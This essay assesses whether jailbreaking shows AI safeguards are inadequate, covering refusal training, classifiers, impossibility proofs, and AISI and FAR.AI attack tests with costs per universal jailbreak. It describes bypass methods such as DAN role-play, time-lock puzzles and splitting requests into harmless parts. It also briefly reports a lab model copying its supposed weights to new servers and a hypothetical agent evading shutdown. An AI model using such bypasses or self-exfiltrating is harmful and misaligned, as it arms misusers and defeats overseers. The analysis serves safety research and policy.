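# Does jailbreaking show that AI safeguards are not enough, and is misuse a more pressing risk than loss of control?

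## What jailbreaking is and what it is said to prove

A jailbreak is an input or series of inputs that gets an AI model to do something its developer's safeguards should have blocked. Safeguards are measures to stop harmful use, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, or limiting who can use it. Users jailbroke OpenAI's ChatGPT on the day it came out in late 2022, and four years of work on defences have made jailbreaking harder but have not stopped it.

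Some people conclude from this record that safeguards cannot prevent harmful use. Some go further and say that misuse of today's models deserves more attention than the danger of advanced AI escaping human control. The second claim needs far more evidence than the first, and jailbreaks provide only a small part of that evidence.

### How a chat model comes to refuse

A language model begins with no tendency to refuse anything. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, describes the first stage of training, called pre-training. Over weeks or months, a developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text and other content through the model and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. The result is a "base model", which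 has learned from everything in the data, including virology papers. If it is given the opening lines of a recipe for poison, it will tend to continue the recipe.

The model learns to refuse afterwards, through refusal training. People rate its answers, and the developer trains it to give the kind of answer that rates well. If raters prefer a polite refusal to help with a bomb, the model learns to decline such requests. Developers also write their own attacks and train the model to resist them. But Bengio and colleagues point out that a developer needs a specific example of a failure before training against it, so attackers keep finding new ones and developers have to keep catching up.

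Refusal training also leaves much of the underlying knowledge in place. Developers would like to remove dangerous abilities altogether, but Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) judged in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, that this had "remained elusive technically" and might damage useful abilities too. A model that refuses to explain something can therefore often still explain it when jailbroken.

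So developers put more checks around the model. A classifier is a separate, usually smaller, AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair built at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. One screens the user's request. The other screens the answer as the model produces it. At each token (a word or piece of a word), it estimates the chance that the complete answer will be harmful, and it cuts the answer off once the estimate passes a threshold. The team trained both on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and restricted topics. For example, according to *Protecting LLMs from Jailbreaks* in Communications of the ACM, Claude will answer questions about mustard but not about mustard gas. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running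 the model and raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

Anthropic also lists slower, more powerful classifiers that look for jailbreaks after the fact, rewards for outsiders who report them, and contractors who watch forums and black markets. It lets some users skip the classifiers after vetting them by hand, a form of trusted access. This approach is defence in depth, in which an attacker has to get past several imperfect safeguards, each of which may catch what another missed. How much this helps depends on whether the layers fail separately, because three layers that the same trick defeats give no more protection against it than one would.

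### A bad answer and a dependable helper

Jailbreaking includes both getting a chatbot to swear and getting it to coach a user through months of work on a chemical weapon. Any count of jailbreaks that lumps these together is a very poor measure of danger.

According to Sharma and colleagues, a jailbreak must meet three conditions to give a non-expert serious help with a weapon. The answers must be reliable, because a novice cannot check them. The technique must work on the vast majority of the questions that come up in the process. The answers must also be detailed and specific, beyond general knowledge. They define a universal jailbreak as a technique that meets all three conditions.

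Reliability matters because a project may need many correct answers. Suppose a technique yields a correct, complete answer four times in five, and a project needs twenty. If the failures are independent, the chance that all twenty are right is 0.8 to the power of 20, or about 1%. An expert would spot the four or so bad answers and ask again, but a novice might not know which ones they were.

Testers do not agree on what counts as a "universal" jailbreak, and the definition they choose affects the result. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early version of their system (known as red-teaming) by trying to get it to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody got all ten answered at even half the detail an unguarded model would give. At roughly full detail, the best attacker got six answered. Under a looser definition,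 six out of ten might have counted as a success.

How dangerous a jailbreak is depends on the model as well as the technique. Sharma and colleagues count "Do Anything Now", or DAN, a family of role-play jailbreaks from ChatGPT's first months, as universal. Yet Vice's *People are 'Jailbreaking' ChatGPT to Make It Endorse Racism, Conspiracies* describes people using DAN to extract curse words, slurs and conspiracy theories. An equally broad technique would be more dangerous on a model able to guide difficult laboratory work.

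### Attacks by the user and attacks on the user

In a jailbreak, the user attacks the model's safeguards. This differs from prompt injection, where a third party hides instructions in a web page, email or database that the model reads while working for an innocent user. The hidden text might tell an assistant to forward the user's private files. Simon Willison, a programmer who helped to popularise the term "prompt injection", complained in a post that people kept using it to mean jailbreaking (Willison, 2024).

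*International AI Safety Report 2025*, an update on safeguards (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), uses "prompt injection" for any input designed to get round safeguards. The 2026 report by the same group uses it for hidden instructions that make an agent (an AI system that takes actions with little supervision) act against its user. Anyone quoting an attack statistic has to check which kind of attack the testers measured.

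Prompt injection persists because instructions and data reach the model as one stream of text. Willison (2026) reports research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell confirming that models cannot reliably separate their own privileged text from untrusted input. This creates a risk for anyone who lets an agent read their email, but it is weaker evidence about whether a malicious user can get help with weapons, since that user must get past refusal training and classifiers.

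### Who intends the harm

Misuse is the use of an AI system to cause harm intentionally. For example, a hacker misuses a model by getting its help to attack a power grid. Prompt injection can also be misuse, but in that case someone other than the user intends the harm.

Loss of control occurs when AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them, and those people cannot easily stop or correct them. Nobody has to intend the harm. Suppose a company puts an agent in charge of its cloud servers. When the operators try to shut the agent down, it copies itself to outside machines and carries on with a task that nobody wants. Bengio and colleagues use the term only for severe cases, where regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible, and not for the ordinary misbehaviour of present systems.

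Shah and colleagues make a similar distinction, based on whether the user or the AI system is the adversary, and they warn that real cases can involve both. A system with aims of its own might recruit a criminal to help steal its weights, or a person might deliberately instruct a system to escape control. The distinction is still useful because vetting customers does little to stop a model from misbehaving when the customer is honest.

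### From ChatGPT's first day to 2026

*Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day*, a roundup from late 2022, records that users had found several ways past ChatGPT's refusals by the end of its first day. The DAN prompt followed in December. People wrote most of these early jailbreaks by hand and shared what worked. Aman Priyanshu, a researcher at Cisco, told *Communications of the ACM* that refusal training became less effective once attackers had automated techniques.

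By 2025 the leading developers worried less about embarrassing text and more about weapons. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all released models with extra safeguards that year because their own tests could not rule out that the models might help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes deliberately narrow safeguards for its model Claude Opus 4. They target help with extended, end-to-end weapons work beyond what people could already do without a language model, so the aim was no longer to stop every bad answer.

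Sharma and colleagues reported over 3,000 hours of red-teaming without a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* later reported one from a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws. Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, presented a successor that needs less computing power, and British and American government testers were among those who attacked versions of it. When Anthropic announced the successor, it conceded that no AI system then on the market had perfectly robust defences. In June 2026 the company had to withdraw its Claude Fable 5 model over a jailbreak.

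### The argument in six steps

The case for putting misuse first, when it starts from jailbreaks, runs like this:

1. Attackers can bypass every safeguard.
2. So safeguards cannot reliably prevent harmful use.
3. A model gives real help to someone who has bypassed its safeguards.
4. Harm of this kind is happening already, or is near.
5. Loss of control is more speculative.
6. So misuse should get more attention than loss of control.

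Mathematical proofs and attack tests are relevant to step 1, but the word "every" is hard to justify with either. A test covers only the systems the testers attacked, and a proof covers only safeguards that fit its assumptions. For instance, a proof about filters does not automatically apply to a check on a customer's identity.

Step 2 does not follow from step 1 by logic alone. Burglars can pick any ordinary lock, yet locks still prevent burglaries. A safeguard's value depends on the time, money and skill a bypass takes, and on the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that obtain a harmful answer. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards team, told reporters that no system is perfect, but that requiring enough effort deters a lot of people. According to Bengio and colleagues, as of November 2025 sophisticated attackers succeeded about half the time when given ten tries.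 If the tries were independent, each would succeed roughly 7% of the time, and a developer who banned accounts after three tries would cut the attackers' chance of success to about 19%, provided they could not open new accounts. Whether 19% is tolerable depends on the harm. It would be a large improvement for fraud, but even one success may be too many if the attacker is seeking a weapon that could kill millions.

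Attackers can also avoid safeguards entirely by using an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. In *Jailbreaking*, a post for the security company Blue41, Van hamme expects malicious actors to prefer this route because altering a model once is easier than finding a way past each new defence. If that is right, step 2 could be true of AI in general even if one company's safeguards work well.

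The relevant evidence for step 3 is uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with a model than with the tools they already had. Researchers measure it by giving a task to people with the model and to people with, say, only the internet, then comparing the results. An attack test cannot replace this comparison, because a forbidden answer may be wrong or already in a textbook. Van hamme argues that jailbreaks have so far yielded little that people couldn't get from search engines and textbooks, and that this will change as models improve. The claim that jailbreaks have yielded little needs checking against each new generation of models.

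Step 4 depends on records of incidents. Bengio and colleagues find that AI-assisted scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery are well documented, though systematic figures on how common they are remain scarce. A record of misuse doesn't always show that a safeguard failed, because a fraudster who asks for a polite business email may get one without any jailbreak. Widespread fraud is also poor evidence that a biological attack is near.

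Evidence on step 5 comes from laboratory experiments, records of how AI agents behave in use, and expert forecasts. Bengio and colleagues say loss of control would require three things: AI systems able to undermine human control, a propensity to do so, and deployment somewhere that gives them the opportunity. In at least one laboratory study, researchers presented files as a model's own weights, and the model copied them to new servers. At the time, models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. The 2026 report concluded that current systems lacked the abilities for loss of control, but it drew on evidence published before December 2025, which is old for this subject. Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is, and some consider human extinction a plausible outcome. Calling the danger "speculative" means that it is uncertain and leaves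 open how large it would be.

Step 6 is a judgement about where effort should go, so it needs all of this plus a view on how bad each outcome would be and how much difference extra work would make. Steps 1 and 2 can both be true while step 6 is false. Jailbreaks might often get past safeguards but produce answers that add little to what criminals can already do. Or misuse might be five times as likely as loss of control to end in catastrophe, while a loss-of-control catastrophe would be a hundred times worse.

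Jailbreaks are also hard to use as evidence that misuse is a more pressing risk than loss of control, because they give reason to worry about both. A developer who cannot get a model to refuse reliably has some reason to doubt its other trained behaviour. Some remedies also apply to both risks. Shah and colleagues use monitoring and access limits against malicious users and misbehaving models. Others may reduce one risk but increase the other. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current techniques for making AI follow human goals plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, since a system that does what people want can also do what malicious people want.

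Step 6 could be true even if step 1 were false. If no attacker could ever jailbreak a commercial model, people could still misuse models they had downloaded.

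## Mathematical arguments that no safeguard can be perfect

A proof that every safeguard has a gap would establish step 1 of the argument without any product testing. Several groups have proved roughly this kind of result, but each result covers only some safeguards. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) covers training the model itself to behave well. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) and *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) cover filters around the model.

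### Bringing back a rare behaviour

Wolf and colleagues treat a language model as a blend of two sources of text, one well behaved and one badly behaved. Before anyone types a prompt, the bad source has a small weight, α, and the good source has the rest. Refusal training makes α smaller, but the proof assumes that α stays above zero.

A prompt shifts these weights. If a passage is much more typical of the bad source than of the good one, a model given that passage will more often continue in the bad style. The calculation is Bayes' rule:

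odds after the prompt = starting odds × (chance that the bad source writes the prompt ÷ chance that the good source writes it)

The proof also assumes that the two sources stay distinguishable however long the prompt gets. A number β measures how different they are. A sentence taken from the bad source typically multiplies that source's odds by at least e^β, where e is about 2.718.

Suppose the bad source has a weight of one in a million and β is 1, so each sentence multiplies the odds in its favor by e. The odds are about 1 to 45 after ten sentences, 1.2 to 1 after 14, and 485 to 1 after 20. If better training had cut the starting weight a thousandfold, to one in a billion, the attacker would have needed 21 sentences instead of 14 to pass even odds.

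In general, a prompt of (1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) sentences is enough to bring the model within ε of the bad source's level, on a scale where each sentence scores between −1 and +1. With the numbers above and an ε of 0.1, that is about 18 sentences. Some common defences force the attacker to write a longer prompt but don't prevent the attack. If the developer generates 1,000 answers and shows only the best-behaved one, the attacker needs about seven more sentences. In a conversation, the model's own refusals push the odds back down, so the attacker has to write more to compensate.

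Wolf and colleagues tried this on Llama 2 13B chat, a 2023 open-weight model from Meta, using the trait of agreeableness. They couldn't extract a "bad source" from the model, so they trained a copy to behave badly and fed its sentences to the original. The original started behaving badly after roughly three sentences. They also estimated that β was five times larger in the chat model than in the same model before refusal training, so they conjectured that training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out. If so, training could reduce the number of sentences needed to bring out the behaviour. A behaviour with a weight of one in a thousand and a β of 1 reaches even odds after seven sentences, while one with a weight of one in a million and a β of 5 takes only three.

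The mathematical model omits classifiers that read prompts and companies that close accounts. A classifier may flag fourteen sentences typical of a badly behaved source. The attacker also needs to know which sentences to write. To find them by training a bad copy of a commercial model, customers need the developer to let them train it further, though they might use a different model instead. Most importantly, the theorem concerns whether the next sentence is bad. A language model prompted into writing disagreeable sentences may still fail to give a correct procedure for making a nerve agent, which is much harder to produce.

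### Filters that judge meaning

Glukhov and colleagues began with code, using Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation. The theorem concerns properties of what a program does, as opposed to how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property. A filter therefore cannot block all malware and pass all harmless code.

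Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a program that searches the even numbers greater than 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action only if it finds one. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which no one has proved or disproved. Running the program for a million steps reveals no forbidden action, but does not show whether it will perform one later.

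A cautious filter could refuse to run the program, and little would be lost. The difficulty arises only if the filter must block everything forbidden and also pass everything permitted. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) proved in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that, for a model that can output any text, such a filter exists if and only if some algorithm can decide whether a text breaks the policy. A list of banned phrases meets this condition, but a ban on code that would do damage when run does not. When a policy fails the condition, any filter that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted texts.

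Infinitely many errors can still be rare, just as there are infinitely many powers of ten but only ten of them among the whole numbers up to a billion. Amer and colleagues state that their result sets no minimum for the average error rate and does not show that guardrails are ineffective.

Rice's theorem also assumes unlimited memory, so Glukhov and colleagues concede that it does not strictly apply to real computers. They therefore added an argument for texts of limited length. They assume that the model can put its answers into any code the user chooses, and that the filter must treat coded versions of forbidden texts as forbidden too but doesn't have the key. Any innocent-looking text could then stand for a forbidden one under some code, so the filter has to block everything or nothing.

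This proof is valid, but it sets a very strict standard for the filter, which must block even a poem because somebody might have a key that turns it into a bomb recipe. If the key works only for that poem, the recipe is in the key, and the model has given the attacker nothing. Attackers would have to rely on general-purpose codes, whose output often looks like gibberish that a filter can block. The proof also covers only filters that examine the answer alone. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it does not apply to a system that examines the request and the answer together.

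### Harmless pieces of a harmful whole

Their most practical argument is that a user could build something harmful, such as ransomware, from harmless parts without using codes. Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Its components, including the code that encrypts files, all have many legitimate uses. A user could ask for each one in a separate conversation and put them together afterwards. A filter that checks one conversation at a time would correctly allow every request.

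However, the user has to know which pieces to ask for and how to combine them. Glukhov and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that will output any letter of the alphabet. A user could get any forbidden text from it one letter at a time, but only if they already knew the text. The approach is therefore more useful to a competent programmer who wants to save time than to a novice who wants to build a weapon. The novice is at less of a disadvantage if the model will also explain how to combine the pieces, which Glukhov and colleagues think may be possible in practice.

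They conclude that developers should treat the problem as one of computer security, with access controls and monitoring of users. Monitoring helps because a company that keeps an account's history can look at all the pieces together, unless the attacker spreads them over several accounts.

### Filters weaker than the model

Ball and colleagues, including the Turing Award-winning cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, start from the fact that filters have to use little compute. Developers run them on every request, so they make them much smaller than the model. This makes it possible to write a message that the model can decipher but the filter can't.

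The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic construction that is quick to make but takes a set amount of computation to solve. The attacker hides a harmful request in a puzzle that the model has enough computation to solve but the filter does not. A filter could block anything that looks like a puzzle, so the attacker also disguises it. A language model picks its words partly at random, and Ball and colleagues replace that randomness with the puzzle, which looks random to anyone unable to solve it. This produces an ordinary-looking prompt.

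They conclude that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a language model that no filter can protect if the filter runs much faster than the model. They assume that time-lock puzzles exist, that the filter has no access to the model's weights, and that it lets innocent prompts through.

The theorem shows that a vulnerable language model exists, which is a much weaker claim than that every language model is vulnerable. Ball and colleagues construct the model themselves, with a special mode that recovers the puzzle, solves it and obeys the hidden request. They admit that its behaviour may be "contrived", and the theorem does not show that Claude or ChatGPT has such a mode. In their published version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), they reply that an outside body imposing a filter without access to the weights needs one that works on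 any model, so a single counterexample is enough. This is a good reply on behalf of a regulator, but it is less convincing for a developer, who only has to protect one model and can look inside it.

Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) presents the result as holding for any filter-based system, which goes beyond the theorem. But the article also describes how Jaiden Fairoze, a researcher at Berkeley, and colleagues exploited the difference in computing power to get forbidden answers from several commercial chatbots, using a method that needed no real cryptography. So the weakness also exists outside the contrived model that the proof covers.

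Ball and colleagues also prove a theorem about filters on the model's answers. It holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. The theorem applies where harm is hard to recognise, and their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. They note that such a filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. The theorem is therefore a bigger worry for people trying to check an advanced system's long-term plans than for those trying to block a bomb recipe.

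They propose building the judgement into the model instead of relying on outside filters, but Wolf and colleagues' theorem is about the limits of doing that by training.

### Harm that depends on context

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that much misuse needs no jailbreak. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email to trick someone into opening a malicious link. The email might only mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to click. Because the malicious part is the web page, which the model never receives, the model would have to refuse all requests for emails to reliably refuse the phishing ones.

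They make similar points about disinformation and biology. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. They cite research in which true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones. Someone working on a biological weapon would mostly ask questions about ordinary laboratory work, so a model guaranteed not to help would have to refuse all bioengineering questions.

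This differs from the theorems because no amount of computing power would help, since the missing information is outside the conversation. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences to be where the attack lands, such as email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses. They also think that judging a whole account after hundreds of requests is far easier than judging each request as it arrives.

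Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some measures belong in the model and others in the system around it. Narayanan and Kapoor concede part of this. They want models to refuse to produce child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever the user plans to do with it. They also think it reasonable for developers to block all nude images, even though a model cannot determine whether the person shown has consented.

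The same reasoning weakens the biology example. Blocking a whole topic does less harm when few honest users need it. Almost everyone needs help with emails, but very few people need detailed help with mustard gas, so a developer can accept some wrongful refusals on topics like that. Anthropic's early classifiers for such topics barely raised refusals on ordinary traffic. The mathematical argument is strongest for fraud and propaganda, where the harmful request and the honest one are often identical.

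### What a bypass costs

Even if all of these proofs applied fully to real products, they would show only that some input gets through, not how hard it is to find. Suppose a bypass exists and each attempt costs one cent. An attacker can expect to spend ten cents if one attempt in ten works, but $100,000 if one in ten million works, and by then the company has had ten million chances to notice.

Encryption is useful even though a known way to bypass it exists, because the bypass is impractical. Anyone could unlock a message encrypted with a 128-bit key by trying every possible key, but at a trillion guesses a second, this would take about five quintillion years on average.

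However, AI safeguards have nothing like this margin, and no one has proved that finding a jailbreak must be hard. Even encryption depends partly on unproved assumptions. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI could end encryption as we know it* points out that whether public-key encryption is fundamentally secure is an open mathematical problem. Ball and colleagues' proof against filters also assumes that some cryptography is hard to break. Attackers can also get around good encryption. Schneier (2026), in *The Intersection of Encryption and AI*, recalls warning in 2010 that cryptography could not solve problems such as viruses and stolen credit card numbers.

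Locks are a closer comparison in that they only delay an attacker, but they differ from AI safeguards in two ways. A burglar has to pick each lock separately, whereas one person who finds a jailbreak can publish it for everyone. But a developer who learns of the jailbreak can update the filter for all users at once, which no locksmith can do. Which difference matters more depends on how quickly jailbreaks spread and how quickly developers respond, and none of the theorems covers either.

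Imperfect safeguards can also differ greatly in how well they work. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports a test in which an attack succeeded 74% of the time against an undefended model. A guard model, which is a kind of classifier, cut the rate to 3%, while five of six other safeguards made no clear difference. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, found that more filtering effort lowered the rate of harmful outputs on every model they tried, then levelled off above zero. They identified harm by keywords, which can mistake a harmless answer for a harmful one, so the remaining rate may be partly an artefact.

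The theorems may still matter in practice even if the cases they describe are rare, because attackers look for such cases on purpose. Pérez-Acle ran 2.2 million random programs and found that the troublesome ones were adversarial rather than typical, which is reassuring about accidents but much less so about attackers. Ball and colleagues give a precedent from 2016, when thieves took over $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network through a flaw that had seemed contrived. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) goes further and argues that training can push models towards the worst case. That argument concerns detecting models with bad aims of their own, so it matters more for loss of control than for jailbreaks.

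Newer theorems also cast doubt on the word "every" in step 1. In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) studied defences that rewrite a prompt before the model receives it. They gave a computer-checked proof that such a defence cannot at once leave all safe prompts unchanged, treat similar prompts similarly and make every output safe. For example, if prompts are scored for risk from 0 to 1 and anything below 0.5 counts as safe, a defence that leaves safe prompts unchanged will not alter prompts at 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999. If it has no sudden jumps, it must also leave a prompt at 0.5 unchanged. A prompt exactly on the borderline is not much of a threat, and showing that clearly unsafe prompts get through takes further assumptions. The theorem also does not cover most of the safeguards that developers use, and Bhatt and colleagues list refusal training, blocklists, output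 filters and human review among the exclusions.

Other theorems guarantee some protection under stated assumptions. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) analyses SmoothLLM, a defence that makes several copies of a prompt, changes some characters in each and combines the model's responses. If each altered copy has an 80% chance of defeating the attack, independently of the others, a majority vote over five copies defeats it about 94% of the time. The guarantee depends on the assumption that small changes break the attack, which may fail for attacks that rely more on a prompt's meaning than on its exact characters.

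Amer and colleagues conclude that no filter can exactly meet a rule that a system must never produce harmful content, if "harmful" depends on meaning or effect. They sensibly prefer rules that state a tolerated error rate and the kind of use and attacker it assumes. Testers have begun to measure attackers' costs, and *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how many dollars it takes to find a universal jailbreak for a given model and type of harm.

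## Attack tests on commercial models

Since November 2023 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested leading AI models. Its staff work with the developers, pose as attackers and try to get forbidden answers. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), they had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a range of malicious requests, for every system they had tested. The answers they got this way were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

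This is strong evidence for step 1 of the argument, that attackers can bypass every safeguard. It covers only models released by October 2025, and the attackers were specialists. But the team succeeded every time for two years, which probably wasn't just luck, so it is reasonable to expect that attackers can bypass the next system's safeguards too, even without a formal proof.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

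AISI measured how long it took an expert to jailbreak two models, released six months apart, into answering requests for help with biological misuse. The first took 10 minutes, with an attack that was already public. The second took over 7 hours, and the expert had to invent a new attack.

Seven hours is about one working day, and a group that wanted a biological weapon could easily pay someone for that if it could find anyone with the skill. AISI expects a novice to need far longer, but an attacker only has to find the technique once and can then reuse it until the developer notices. The fortyfold increase comes from a single pair of models, so it is a poor guide to how fast safeguards are improving across the industry.

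Other comparisons show that the improvement is uneven. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the AISI team's work, describes a model that took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful topics. The developer had focused on a narrow set of biological requests. This explains how a company can publish impressive safety results for a new model on the same day that users post toxic output from it. Jailbreaking times also differ between developers, with the latest models from some taking about 30 minutes and those from others about 5 hours.

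AISI found little sign that smarter models are harder to fool. In data from a public attack competition, general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. The institute attributes most of the difference to how much work each company does on its defences. If so, new models will not be better protected unless companies work to make them so. Davies adds that attackers have improved each time defenders have, and thinks the problem is "a long way" from solved against dedicated adversaries.

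### How a classifier learns what to block

AISI credits Anthropic's classifiers, among other defences, for the progress on biology. The 2025 version was a pair of classifiers that checked requests and answers separately.

A classifier scores each conversation for how likely it is to be harmful, and after training, the developer chooses a threshold score for blocking. A lower threshold blocks more attacks but also more honest users. To compare designs fairly, Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold for each one so that it would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Otherwise, a classifier could look effective by blocking nearly everything.

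The 2025 design's answer classifier checked answers without the request, so it could miss harmful ones written in disguised language. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built an "exchange classifier", which checks the answer alongside the request while the model is still writing. It resisted attacks better but needed 50% more computing power than the older pair of classifiers.

They use a probe to reduce the computation needed. While a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a weighted sum of these numbers, with the weights trained so that harmful text gets a high score. The model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. For a mid-sized open-weight model, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the probe would take about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate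 classifier.

The probe was hard to train because each training conversation has one label, harmful or harmless, but the probe must give a score after every token. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph about laboratory safety, and only one goes on to describe a weapon. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% for the shared paragraph, because half the answers containing it are labelled harmful. So the team gave most weight in training to the places where the probe scored harm highest. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word would not trigger it.

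In the final system, the probe scores every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The system combines the two scores, weighting the probe 55% and the classifier 45%. Out of 100,000 ordinary exchanges, about 5,500 reach the larger classifier and the system refuses about 50. The combination works well partly because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. Two ordinary classifiers gave more similar results, so adding a second one helped less.

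### Paying people to break the classifiers

Anthropic tested each design with a bug bounty. Participants had to find one technique that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted a bypass as high-risk if it got at least six of the eight answered with half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk bypasses | Bypasses that got all eight answers | Computing cost (older pair = 100) |
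|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 |
| Two-stage version, without a probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 28 |
| Final version, with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 |

Participants spent about 1,736 hours attacking the final version and found one high-risk bypass, which took 30 hours. The four complete bypasses of the older pair took an average of 27 hours each, compared with 100 hours for the exchange classifier.

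The reduction in cost is clear, but the ranking by robustness is less certain because there were so few bypasses. At the older pair's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce between three and four high-risk bypasses on average, but about 12% of the time they would produce one or none by chance. At the exchange classifier's rate, there would be about an even chance of one or none. The final version is probably more robust than the older pair, but this test can't show that it is more robust than the exchange classifier. Anthropic also changed the questions and payments between rounds.

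A bounty is also a limited test, because attackers who keep adjusting their methods have beaten deployed classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, using automated tools and substantial effort.

Getting past a classifier can make a model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues measured this with GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74% of them right, but only 49% under one attack and 32% under another. AISI's jailbreaks reduced accuracy much less, so the loss depends heavily on the technique. Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find techniques that preserve more accuracy.

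### Who gets refused by mistake

The 2025 classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, which made them awkward to deploy. Cunningham and colleagues ran the final version in the background on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it would have refused 0.05% of exchanges.

That average could greatly understate the problem for scientists, since most people never ask a chatbot about viruses. If biologists sent 1% of the traffic and received all the refusals, the system would block 5% of their exchanges.

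LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* tested 61 legitimate research tasks on 16 combinations of models and surrounding software, and found refusal rates from 7% to 74%. On 46 fictional tasks that concealed a biological hazard, the rates ranged from 1% to 62%. These figures include refusals by the models themselves, so they don't measure Anthropic's classifiers in particular. LatchBio may also have an interest in the results, because it makes software for biologists, the people whom these refusals annoy. Even so, an average of one in 2,000 matters little to a biologist whose model refuses half of a day's work.

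### Fifteen hundred ready-made attacks

AISI doesn't name the models in its comparisons, and Anthropic's bounty covered only its own models. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation in Berkeley, ran the same attacks on each of four named models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5.

The *AI Security Leaderboard* broke known jailbreaks down into 67 components, most of them adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. These can be combined in over 100 million ways. It drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500. The method was deliberately simple, and The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* calls it "almost aggressively unglamorous".

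Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the team tested in rounds. They first tried each attack on eight requests from each of five topics: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. If an attack worked on at least half of the requests for a topic, they tried it on 24 more, and if it passed again, they tried it on the full set of 72. FAR.AI called an attack universal if it worked on at least 75% of the full set for at least one topic.

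This definition is looser than the one in Anthropic's bounty, since an attack can fail on 18 of the 72 requests and still count. The one high-risk bypass of Anthropic's final classifier succeeded on six of eight questions, which is also 75%, so it might have been "universal" by FAR.AI's rule, although the questions and grading were different.

None of the 1,500 attacks was universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Against Grok 4.5, 63 of the random attacks (about 6%) and 385 of the expert's (77%) were universal. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 18 and 231. Anyone who knows which attack components tend to work can do far better than by combining them at random.

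According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the results, the random search cost an average of about $58 per universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For cyberattacks alone, the average for Grok was $24.

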